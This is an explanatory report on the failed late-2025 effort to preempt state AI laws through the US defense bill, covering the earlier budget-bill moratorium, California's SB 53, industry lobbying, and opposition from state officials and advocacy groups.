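# The failed attempt to block state AI laws through the US defense bill, November–December 2025

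## State AI laws and the first attempt to block them

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives tried to use the annual defense bill to override state artificial intelligence laws. President Donald Trump and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, supported them. Governors, state attorneys general, state legislators, AI safety groups and members of both parties in Congress objected, and on 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the provision would not go into the bill. Nine days later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In July the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a similar provision, which banned enforcement of state AI laws, from a budget bill. The terms of the November dispute come largely from that earlier one.

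### Preemption and its forms

Congress makes laws for the whole country, and each state legislature makes laws for its own state. When the two conflict, valid federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law without mentioning the states, by passing a law that conflicts with theirs or that takes over a whole field of regulation. It can also write that no state may enforce laws of a certain kind. Frazier and Thierer (2025), who support the proposed moratorium, call this express preemption in their guide, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. A president's executive order cannot preempt state law by itself.

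Much of the argument in 2025 was about the separate question of what, if anything, Congress should put in place of the state laws. A federal standard replaces state AI rules with national ones. Those rules can be a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, as in the Clean Air Act, which sets a national minimum and lets states go further.

A moratorium bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a set number of years and sets no federal rules in the meantime. Its supporters pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access and imposed no federal tax in its place. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) responds that the 1998 act dealt with one well-defined activity, taxation, whereas an AI moratorium would affect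 employment, health care, housing and elections.

Congress can also attach a condition to federal money, so that a state keeps its legal power to regulate AI but loses a grant if it uses that power. The larger the grant, the less free the state is to choose.

### The laws at stake

States had become the main makers of AI rules because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The number of laws they made in 2025 depends on how an AI law is defined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 150, including 20 in California, up from fewer than ten in 2020. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives New York University's count of 159 laws in 46 states. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, from the legislative tracking firm MultiState, reports 144 laws out of 1,208 bills introduced.

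Supporters of preemption called the result a patchwork because a company working nationwide might have to follow 50 different sets of rules. The totals overstate the burden. Of MultiState's 144 laws, 67 restrict deepfakes and only 28 place mandates, mostly narrow ones, on private companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which followed only bills likely to affect how companies build and use AI, found 210 in 42 states, of which just 20 had passed their legislatures. Still, a single California law can reach most of the industry because several of the biggest developers are based there.

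The most important California law in this dispute was SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before releasing it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

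New York's legislature had passed a similar but stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In November 2025 the bill was still before Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until 1 January to sign it, veto it or negotiate changes. New York enacted a frontier law before the end of the year.

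Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead targeted discrimination by automated systems in areas such as housing, employment and education. It placed a duty of care on companies that use such systems as well as those that build them, so it would have reached far beyond the AI industry. In August 2025 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who also favored a federal moratorium, signed a bill delaying the act from February to June 2026. The original never took effect, because Polis signed a narrower replacement in May 2026, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) recounts. Utah, a Republican state, had passed a much lighter law that required disclosure when a person is interacting with AI.

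### What each design would do to SB 53

The effect of a federal standard on SB 53 would depend on the standard's wording. If Congress set a ceiling, California's reporting duties would no longer apply, but developers would have to meet whatever duties Congress had written instead. If Congress set a floor, California could still enforce any part of SB 53 that was stricter than the federal standard.

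The text the House passed in May 2025 indicates how a moratorium would have affected SB 53. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints it in full. The text would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that facilitate AI, for instance by speeding up permits, but not laws that impose a "documentation" requirement specifically on AI, and most of what SB 53 requires is documentation. It also exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty, but SB 53's penalties are civil. California would therefore have kept SB 53 on its books but been unable to enforce its main duties, and developers would have had no federal duty to publish anything in the meantime. The whistleblower clauses might have fared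 better in court, since they govern how employers treat staff and affect models only indirectly.

Under a condition on federal money, California could have kept enforcing SB 53 in full by giving up the grant. A rich state might well do that, but a poorer state where many homes still lack broadband would find it harder.

### The moratorium of May to July 2025

In 2024, Adam Thierer proposed a moratorium modeled on the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Thierer, who co-wrote the guide quoted above, is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He wanted a "learning period" to give companies some breathing space and allow a national market to form. He did not help draft what Congress later considered, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

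The House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, released that draft on 11 May 2025. It was in the budget bill, Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, in a section giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems. The committee approved it on 14 May, and the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Guthrie later admitted that the committee had not "socialized" the idea enough among House Republicans.

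Republicans chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass fiscal legislation by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, and a ban on enforcing state laws is hard to present as a budget measure. So on 5 June Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version that tied the ban to federal funding. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet service, and made a state's eligibility depend on pausing its AI rules.

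The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions obey the Byrd Rule, cleared this, reopened the question, and decided on 27 June that the condition could stand only if it applied to the new $500 million. Cruz said it had never applied to anything else. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, read the draft differently because one clause let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from any state out of compliance, without limiting which funds. A state that accepted a small part of the new money and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could have lost its entire BEAD award. They also thought companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws, as airlines had done under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. If they were right, a state that took the money would have faced something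 close to the House's ban.

State officials had been objecting since May, when forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders. StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium* quotes their central complaint, that the bill offered no rules to replace the ones it would block, "leaving Americans entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI". "Entirely" is an overstatement because, as Frazier and Thierer point out, ordinary consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law would still have applied to AI. But none of those laws requires a developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident before someone has a legal claim.

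Seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, sent a letter on 27 June that was harder for the Senate's leaders to dismiss than the earlier one. They praised the budget bill as a whole but asked Congress to remove this provision. They cited Arkansas's rules on sexually explicit AI images and Utah's disclosure law as examples of what it would block. One signer, Mike Kehoe, governed Missouri, which by Stanford's count had never passed an AI law but stood to lose the power to pass one. Both letters concerned the budget bill; the letters against the defense bill came in the autumn.

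Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried more specifically about state protections for performers and children. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers against AI imitation of their voices, and Blackburn had long worked on children's safety online. On 29 June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted state laws on those subjects, but only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In a second commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies and so would probably fail the test Blackburn had just agreed to. A letter from 130 organizations made the same point about child safety laws. According to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, Cruz would not remove the phrase, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal.

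Blackburn explained that the text could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She added that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own preemptive federal laws on children's safety and privacy. She was arguing for a federal standard and had not ruled out preemption on other terms.

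Early on 1 July, during an all-night series of votes on amendments, Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington moved to strike the moratorium. Cruz offered to let the amendment through on a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The amendment passed 99–1. Cruz, who had written the provision, voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50 later that day, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

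The 99–1 vote does not show what the Senate thought of preemption. By then the compromise was dead and its sponsor had given up, so a senator who liked the idea gained nothing by defending it. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, concedes this and attributes the defeat to the way Cruz had to contort the text to fit the budget rules. Republican opposition before the vote is better evidence. If every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, four Republicans needed to join them. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine had put their names to the amendment, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had been planning one since early June. Cruz was therefore at best one vote from losing, even though he needed only a simple majority. That suggests real Republican resistance to this moratorium, but it doesn't show how the same senators would vote on a preemption bill that included federal protections.

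### Why the defense bill was different

Guthrie promised in July to keep working for preemption. The next large bill certain to pass was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy each year. The House and the Senate each pass their own version. Senior members of the armed services committees and party leaders then negotiate the final text, mostly in private, and both chambers vote on it, usually with no opportunity to amend it. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, which makes it a must-pass bill. Members with unrelated measures try to add them to the final text late, when colleagues who object must accept the addition or vote against the whole defense bill.

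The Byrd Rule does not apply to the NDAA, so supporters no longer needed to tie a moratorium to broadband grants. They could write a plain ban, or a federal standard if they had one. In practice, however, the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which meant at least seven from outside the Republican Party. Because senators vote on the whole package, some might accept a preemption clause to secure the troops' pay. But the Democrats whose votes were needed could also influence what went into the package, whereas in July Republicans had not needed their votes.

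Neither chamber's version of the 2025 defense bill contained AI preemption. *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025), published on 18 November, described two ways to add it. The leaders could write it into the negotiated text, or a member could offer it as an amendment on the floor in December. This time Trump publicly supported preemption, but its supporters had little time because the negotiators hoped to finish before Thanksgiving, on 27 November.

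## The push to add it to the defense bill

### From 17 November to 1 December

Scalise made the plan public on Monday 17 November. When Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, asked about technology measures in the defense bill, he said of preemption, "We're still looking at trying to do that." Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) reprints the story. Punchbowl's reporters noted that Cruz had often said he wanted another attempt, while House leaders had kept quiet until then. They thought preemption would be very hard to pass because the leaders would need votes from some of the people who had defeated the moratorium in July.

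Trump endorsed the idea the next evening on Truth Social, his social network. He called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump had made no such public statement during the summer, according to Duball in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Cruz could only tell colleagues then that the president was on his side, whereas Republicans who objected in November had to disagree with Trump openly.

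On 19 November, news outlets obtained a draft of an executive order against state AI laws, an order that would let the White House act without Congress. House Republican leaders reportedly urged the White House to delay it while they worked on the defense bill, according to a newsletter from The Hill that Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. On 21 November, Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* (2025) cited two sources who said the White House had put the draft on hold. The leaders' request may have been the reason, but Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) raised the possibility that the draft wasn't ready, and added that the delay increased the pressure on Congress to act.

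Sacks and Scalise led the drive, according to people cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Cruz helped Scalise circulate draft language, according to an Axios report cited in Adams's *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (2025). In public, Cruz was more guarded than he had been in June. "The president is pressing forward," he told reporters on 20 November. "We'll see what happens."

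Speaker Mike Johnson's role is harder to establish. On 19 November Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which opposed the measure, told Quinlan that neither Johnson nor the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had done much to advocate for it. Later reports describe pressure from "House GOP leaders" as a group, which presumably includes Johnson, but they don't show how hard he worked for the provision.

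No text had appeared by Thanksgiving. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reports that the dispute continued through the recess and that on 1 December House leaders still wanted to add the provision at Trump's request. The measure needed Democratic votes to pass the Senate. But that same day, two weeks after Scalise's remark, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, told reporters that the proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet". The negotiators planned to release the whole defense bill three days later, on Thursday 4 December.

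### The companies and Leading the Future

Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal. Reuters also lists OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz as having pushed for preemption. Neither report quotes any of the four endorsing a moratorium with no federal rules behind it, or asking Congress to put preemption in the defense bill. Their stated position was therefore closer to Trump's "one Federal Standard" than to the text the House had passed in May. It also committed them to little, because a federal standard can be as strict as SB 53 or require almost nothing.

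The most visible money came from Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but must disclose its donors. Fortune (2025) reported that it started in August 2025 with $100 million promised by backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the end of the year, the super PAC itself had raised $50.3 million, according to a federal filing examined by NOTUS, a Washington news site. Brockman, his wife, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million, which together made up nearly all of the total. Leading the Future reports a total of $125 million for its whole network, but that includes nonprofit groups whose donors are secret, so the figure cannot be confirmed from public filings. Brockman's donations were personal, and NOTUS does not name Meta or Google among the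 backers.

One of those nonprofits, Build American AI, ran the campaign aimed at Congress. On 24 November it announced it would spend $10 million on advertising for a national AI policy that would override state laws. CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) describes a memo that also promised 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week. The group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, had posted a photograph of himself at the White House on 18 November, the day of Trump's post, and said he was there to discuss a national framework. The timing suggests that the two efforts were in contact, but they were separate. NBC News had reported in October that the White House was annoyed with Leading the Future for working with Democratic operatives.

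On 17 November, the day of Scalise's remark, the super PAC announced its first electoral target. It would oppose Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The PAC's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), a repost from CNBC. Bores replied that he had a master's degree in computer science and nearly a decade in the industry, and that if the group feared regulation by someone who knew its business, "they are telling on themselves."

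Three weeks later the super PAC promised to spend at least $10 million against Bores, he writes in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026). This was separate from the $10 million advertising campaign. The super PAC had spent about $8 million against him when he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). His loss is weak evidence that voters dislike AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC attacked him, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). By the time of the primary, Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act in the weaker form that Governor Hochul had negotiated before signing it.

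### What the provision would have contained

Nobody published the proposed text. In the week of Scalise's remark, MacKenzie complained in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that no one outside the talks knew the measure's scope or length. MacKenzie was writing on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the measure. Broadband Breakfast still could not establish what the wording would have been when it published *Scalise* (2025) on 4 December, after the attempt had failed.

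No report with a source inside the November talks says how long the ban would have lasted, but some accounts describe a ten-year ban. Winsome Marketing's *NDAA Push Fails & Republicans Move to Block State AI Laws*, a marketing firm's blog post, states this as fact and gives no source. The Hill, in a later newsletter reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025), uses the ten-year figure only for the budget bill. Writers most likely carried the figure over from the summer attempt, although Cruz had agreed to cut it to five years before that attempt collapsed.

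The reporters who did have such sources describe several drafts. On 20 November, multiple people told Axios that proposals ranged from language mirroring California's SB 53 to a limited form of preemption, and that everything was in flux. Bloomberg's sources spoke that day of preempting "some" state laws, and its later story mentions drafts that would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* relies on one unnamed source, who said negotiators were focusing on a narrower version that might let states keep authority over children's safety and transparency. According to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, Politico reported that leaders were considering combining preemption with federal rules on children's online safety.

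Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), a well-informed account from 5 December, instead describes a proposal to override most state AI laws "without any additional federal regulatory framework". It gives no source for this description, and Axios had reported a range of drafts two weeks earlier. The leaders may have returned to a broad ban at the end, or the phrase may be shorthand for what critics feared. The available evidence suggests they had not settled on one text, and that at least some of the negotiators were trying to narrow the ban.

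The effect on state laws would have depended on which draft Congress chose. If Congress had exempted state transparency laws, SB 53 would have survived almost intact, but Colorado's duty of care would probably have been blocked. If Congress had copied SB 53 into federal law as a ceiling, the largest developers would have kept roughly the duties they already had in California, and New York could not have added stricter ones. The narrower drafts are a little puzzling, because Bloomberg's sources said the drive was meant to stop regulation in New York and California, and exempting transparency laws would have left SB 53, California's main AI safety law, largely in place.

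### The arguments for preemption and the replies

Supporters' first argument was about cost. A company selling one AI product nationwide has to find out what each state requires, pay lawyers to interpret it and check again after every legislative session. Google can afford this more easily than a company with ten employees. Leamer, writing in Semafor, counted about 1,200 AI proposals and laws across the states and argued that start-ups would find them "virtually impossible" to navigate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. S&P Global (2025) explains that the savings would come from cheaper procurement and tax revenue from an AI-driven productivity boom.

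Neither number is very persuasive. Most of Leamer's 1,200 are bills that never passed, and a study cited by TechCrunch found that 69% of the AI laws states adopted in 2025 put no requirements on AI developers. The trade group's estimate is for a ten-year pause, which nobody had shown was being proposed, and its tax revenue depends on assuming that state rules would otherwise hold productivity back. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders add that AI companies already comply with tougher rules in the European Union, and that most industries manage with laws that vary by state. Bores told Tech Brew that state legislators had also been working together to make their AI laws more alike.

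The worry about small companies is a reasonable objection to a law like Colorado's original act, which covered ordinary employers and landlords. It is a much weaker objection to SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers.

A second argument, which would hold even if compliance were cheap, is that California's legislators end up making policy for people in Texas and Virginia who cannot vote them out. Developers usually release one model for the whole country, so they have reason to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, complained that some states were "really impeding" AI. But he also told reporters that he did not want to remove state rules without a thoughtful federal framework to replace them, according to GovTech's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*.

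Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, went further in Semafor and proposed a federal minimum standard. That would not solve the problem of California's influence, since California could still set stricter rules. Lummis thought states had legitimate interests of their own, such as Tennessee's in protecting its singers' voices. Academic opinion is also divided on the value of uniformity. Gundani (2025), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, treats states both as useful laboratories and as obstacles to national consistency. Hung (2026), in a Georgetown Law article, argues that oversight is more resilient when several jurisdictions share it. A mistake in a single national rule would affect the whole country, whereas other states can avoid copying one made in Colorado.

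The constitutional argument that Congress can preempt state AI laws is strong, because AI services constantly cross state lines and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, criticized the White House's plans but told GovTech that nobody disputed Congress's authority to preempt. Some supporters also claimed that state AI laws already violated the "dormant" commerce clause, a doctrine that limits how far states may burden interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law. Hall thought the federal government would probably lose such cases where a law regulated how companies operate within one state. He pointed out that AI companies would have better standing to sue but had not done so. This suggests that they doubted they would win in court, which made action by Congress more important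 to them.

Trump and Vlasto both cited competition with China. "If we don't, then China will easily catch us in the AI race," Trump wrote. If the American lead is small and the technology will decide economic and military power, even a modest delay could do serious harm. But the supporters did not show that state laws were causing any delay. TechCrunch notes that most large developers already test their models and publish results voluntarily, which is close to what SB 53 requires, so the extra burden is unlikely to decide the race with China.

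The White House was also lobbying against a measure aimed at China in the same defense bill. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that Sacks led an effort to keep out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies fill American orders before exporting to China and other "countries of concern". Someone who believes that selling chips abroad strengthens American industry can consistently oppose those restrictions and support preemption. But many members of Congress who worried about China wanted the restrictions, so the argument was not an obvious way to win their votes for preemption.

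Bores accepted that the country should eventually have national AI rules, but he said the current push was to ban states from acting and then wait for Congress. "What's happening right now is not a push for a federal standard," he told Tech Brew. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, likewise said he could consider preemption if a federal standard came with it.

Leamer responded that existing law on fraud and product liability is enough, and that courts can deal with harms after they happen. He confirmed to TechCrunch that his group supported preemption without new federal consumer protections for AI. This largely confirms Bores's description of what the group wanted. His description fits less well with the drafts that contained narrow federal standards, though without a text it is impossible to say how much those standards would have required.

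Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was drafting a fuller federal standard, a bill of more than 200 pages that covered fraud, deepfakes and whistleblowers. It would also require companies that build large language models to test them and publish the results. Lieu hoped to introduce the bill in December and told TechCrunch he had written it to be acceptable to a Republican Congress and president, but it was likely to take months or years to pass. Lieu had introduced 67 bills in the House Science Committee since 2015, and one had become law.

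## The opposition and the decision to drop it

Two days after Scalise's remark, more than 200 organizations wrote to congressional leaders opposing the plan. Governors, state officials and members of Congress soon did the same. Many of them had fought the moratorium in the summer and had their arguments ready. The opponents wanted to protect different state laws, and some would have accepted a federal standard that others would have opposed.

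### Republican governors

Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected within days of Trump's endorsement. DeSantis called adding the measure to the defense bill "an insult to voters", and Sanders wrote "Drop the preemption plan now" (Nusca, 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*). Sanders had led the 17 Republican governors who opposed the moratorium in a June letter, before Trump had publicly taken a side, but in November the same position meant contradicting him. By 2 December her office was more careful. When Adams asked about the ban's return, it praised Trump's leadership on "American AI dominance" and did not repeat the objection. Spencer Cox of Utah had also signed the June letter, but it was Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, who took a leading part in November.

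DeSantis proposed a state law on 4 December, two days after Scalise conceded. The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal* describes an "AI Bill of Rights" that would give parents more control over children's use of chatbots, ban AI therapy and keep Chinese AI tools out of state agencies. It would also stop utilities from charging customers extra to support data centers. DeSantis said a moratorium would have prevented Florida from passing such protections.

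The proposal failed in Florida anyway. In March 2026 the state Senate passed it 35–2, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, also a Republican, said the federal government should handle AI. The House version had not come up in any of its four assigned committees (WUSF, *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'*, 2026), and the bill died on 13 March. DeSantis put the subject on the agenda of a special session in April, and the Senate passed a refiled bill 37–1 (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). Perez again refused to hold a vote.

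Mitchell (2026) reports in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill, and that Leading the Future endorsed him the week before the second refusal. This does not prove that outside pressure decided the matter, because a source close to the House leadership told Mitchell that Perez already opposed the bill. Perez said he expected Congress to act soon, but DeSantis thought the technology companies would never allow it. Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) report in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* that in November 2026 Perez's successor, Sam Garrison, urged the House to treat the dangers of AI with urgency after two years of deferring to Washington.

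### Attorneys general and state legislators

On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from both parties asked congressional leaders to reject a ban on state AI laws. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Letitia James of New York, both Democrats, led the effort with two Republicans, Derek Brown of Utah and John Formella of New Hampshire. The signers represented 32 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands.

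Other published counts are wrong or misleading. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* gives 35 states and the District of Columbia, apparently because it counted the territories as states. Connecticut's attorney general announced 37 signers, according to MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025). The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), which sent the letter, published two different lists. Its press release includes Nevada, but its summary page for the letter (NAAG, 2025) has "NE", which stands for Nebraska. The North Carolina Department of Justice, whose attorney general helped lead the effort, also lists Nevada in its release, so "NE" is probably a typo for "NV".

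The attorneys general listed laws that a ban might block, including rules against sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material, spam calls and the use of algorithms to set rents. They wrote that rushing to block such laws before Congress had set national standards "risks disastrous consequences for our communities", but offered to work with Congress on a substantive federal effort. Slightly fewer attorneys general signed than the forty who had signed the letter in May, but the signatories still included the attorney general of Louisiana, the home state of both Scalise and Speaker Johnson.

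California's Rob Bonta signed the joint letter, but he had already taken a harder line in his own letter, which asked that any federal AI law be "a floor, not a ceiling", the opposite of what the companies wanted (California Attorney General, 2025). Bonta argued that sensible state rules can coexist with innovation, citing the 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies that are based in California. This is weak evidence for SB 53 in particular, since the companies had grown there before the law took effect.

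State legislators had sent a letter a day earlier, on 24 November. It had 280 signers at release, according to MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which publicized the letter, later raised the figure to more than 290. Its announcement, MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, still gives a party breakdown that covers 280 signers: 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states. More than a third of those 280 were Republicans.

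The legislators argued that states answer directly to their residents and may be able to respond to a fast-changing technology sooner than Congress or federal agencies. The leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures, one from Illinois and one from Montana, also opposed preemption by legislation or executive action. They asked for "partnership, not preemption", S&P Global reports. NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, objected more narrowly to preempting the states "before a federal framework is even in place".

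### Members of Congress

Among congressional Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia were the most outspoken opponents. Hawley called the measure "a terrible provision" and welcomed Scalise's decision to leave it out. Greene objected on states' rights grounds, saying "Federalism must be preserved" in a statement quoted by The Washington Stand, a social-conservative outlet. That argument applies to any federal law that stops a state from setting stricter rules, even one with strong protections, so Greene would have been hard to win over by revising the text.

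Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote to Senate Democrats on 20 November asking them to oppose the whole defense bill if it contained a moratorium (Markey and Warren, 2025). Because the bill needed 60 votes, they wrote, "Democrats have direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law." They listed state policies at risk, from children's online safety to the effect of data centers on electricity prices. Brian Schatz was more open to a deal and had said he could consider preemption alongside a federal standard.

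In the House, Doris Matsui of California organized a letter dated 26 November that 81 Democrats signed, including Ted Lieu, who was drafting a federal standard himself. The letter from Rep. Matsui's office (2025) defended SB 53 by name and quoted some of the companies that wanted preemption. OpenAI had said it was "pleased" that California had created a path toward harmonizing with federal rules, and Meta had called the law "a positive step". These quotes were an effective reply to the complaint that California's rules were unbearable, although a company can tolerate one state's law and still not want 50 of them.

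Matsui and her colleagues also cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The result weakens the case for having no rules, but it does not show whether people would rather have those rules from their state or from Congress.

The Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing Democrats, surveyed its members and made opposition its official position by a supermajority. The caucus called state laws "the only recourse" for consumers harmed by AI, which overlooks federal civil rights and consumer protection law. On 3 December, Yvette Clarke of New York and 43 colleagues wrote to the armed services committees about biased algorithms (Rep. Yvette Clarke's office, 2025). Deborah Ross of North Carolina and others sent a separate letter that day about AI-assisted harassment of women and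 girls. Scalise had already conceded, so neither letter can have influenced him, but the final text was not yet public.

### AI safety advocates and their allies

AI safety advocates had a narrower interest than most of the coalition. They mainly wanted to save laws on frontier models, such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws deal with catastrophes that may not have happened yet, whereas a law against sexual deepfakes addresses harm that prosecutors already see.

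Whistleblower organizations made the most detailed safety case in a letter on 2 December, available as Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The individual signers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who had both worked at OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. They argued that outsiders often learn about dangerous practices inside AI companies only when an employee reports them. Whistleblower law usually protects people who report a violation, so blocking state AI laws would leave fewer violations to report. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk even when no specific law has been broken. The signers thought this essential because the most dangerous practices may still be legal. The risks they named included biological weapons and humans losing control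 of AI systems.

The signers' claim that preemption would strip away "all these protections" is too broad, because SB 53's whistleblower clauses might have survived even the ban the House passed in May. The first part of their argument still holds, because the right to report, even if it survived, would be less useful once a company had no duty to publish or follow a safety framework. They supported a federal AI whistleblower bill but refused in advance to accept it in exchange for preemption.

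Americans for Responsible Innovation, the most visible AI safety group in the campaign, talked more in public about families than about catastrophe. After the measure was defeated, the group's president, Brad Carson, said Americans wanted "safeguards that protect kids, workers, and families", according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. This emphasis was probably sensible politics, because chatbots' conversations with suicidal teenagers had been in the news for months, and a Republican governor could campaign on that subject more easily than on incident reports from frontier developers.

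Two other groups concerned with advanced AI, Encode AI and The Alliance for Secure AI, joined the large letter of 19 November published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). It covered hiring, housing, health care and policing at length, and mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons once, at the end of a list. The other signers explain the emphasis:

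- Child-safety groups such as Fairplay and ParentsSOS were concerned about sexualized chatbot conversations and encouragement of self-harm.
- Civil rights groups, among them the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, wanted to keep state laws against discrimination by algorithms.
- Unions such as the Service Employees International Union and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA had members whose jobs, working conditions or voices AI could affect.

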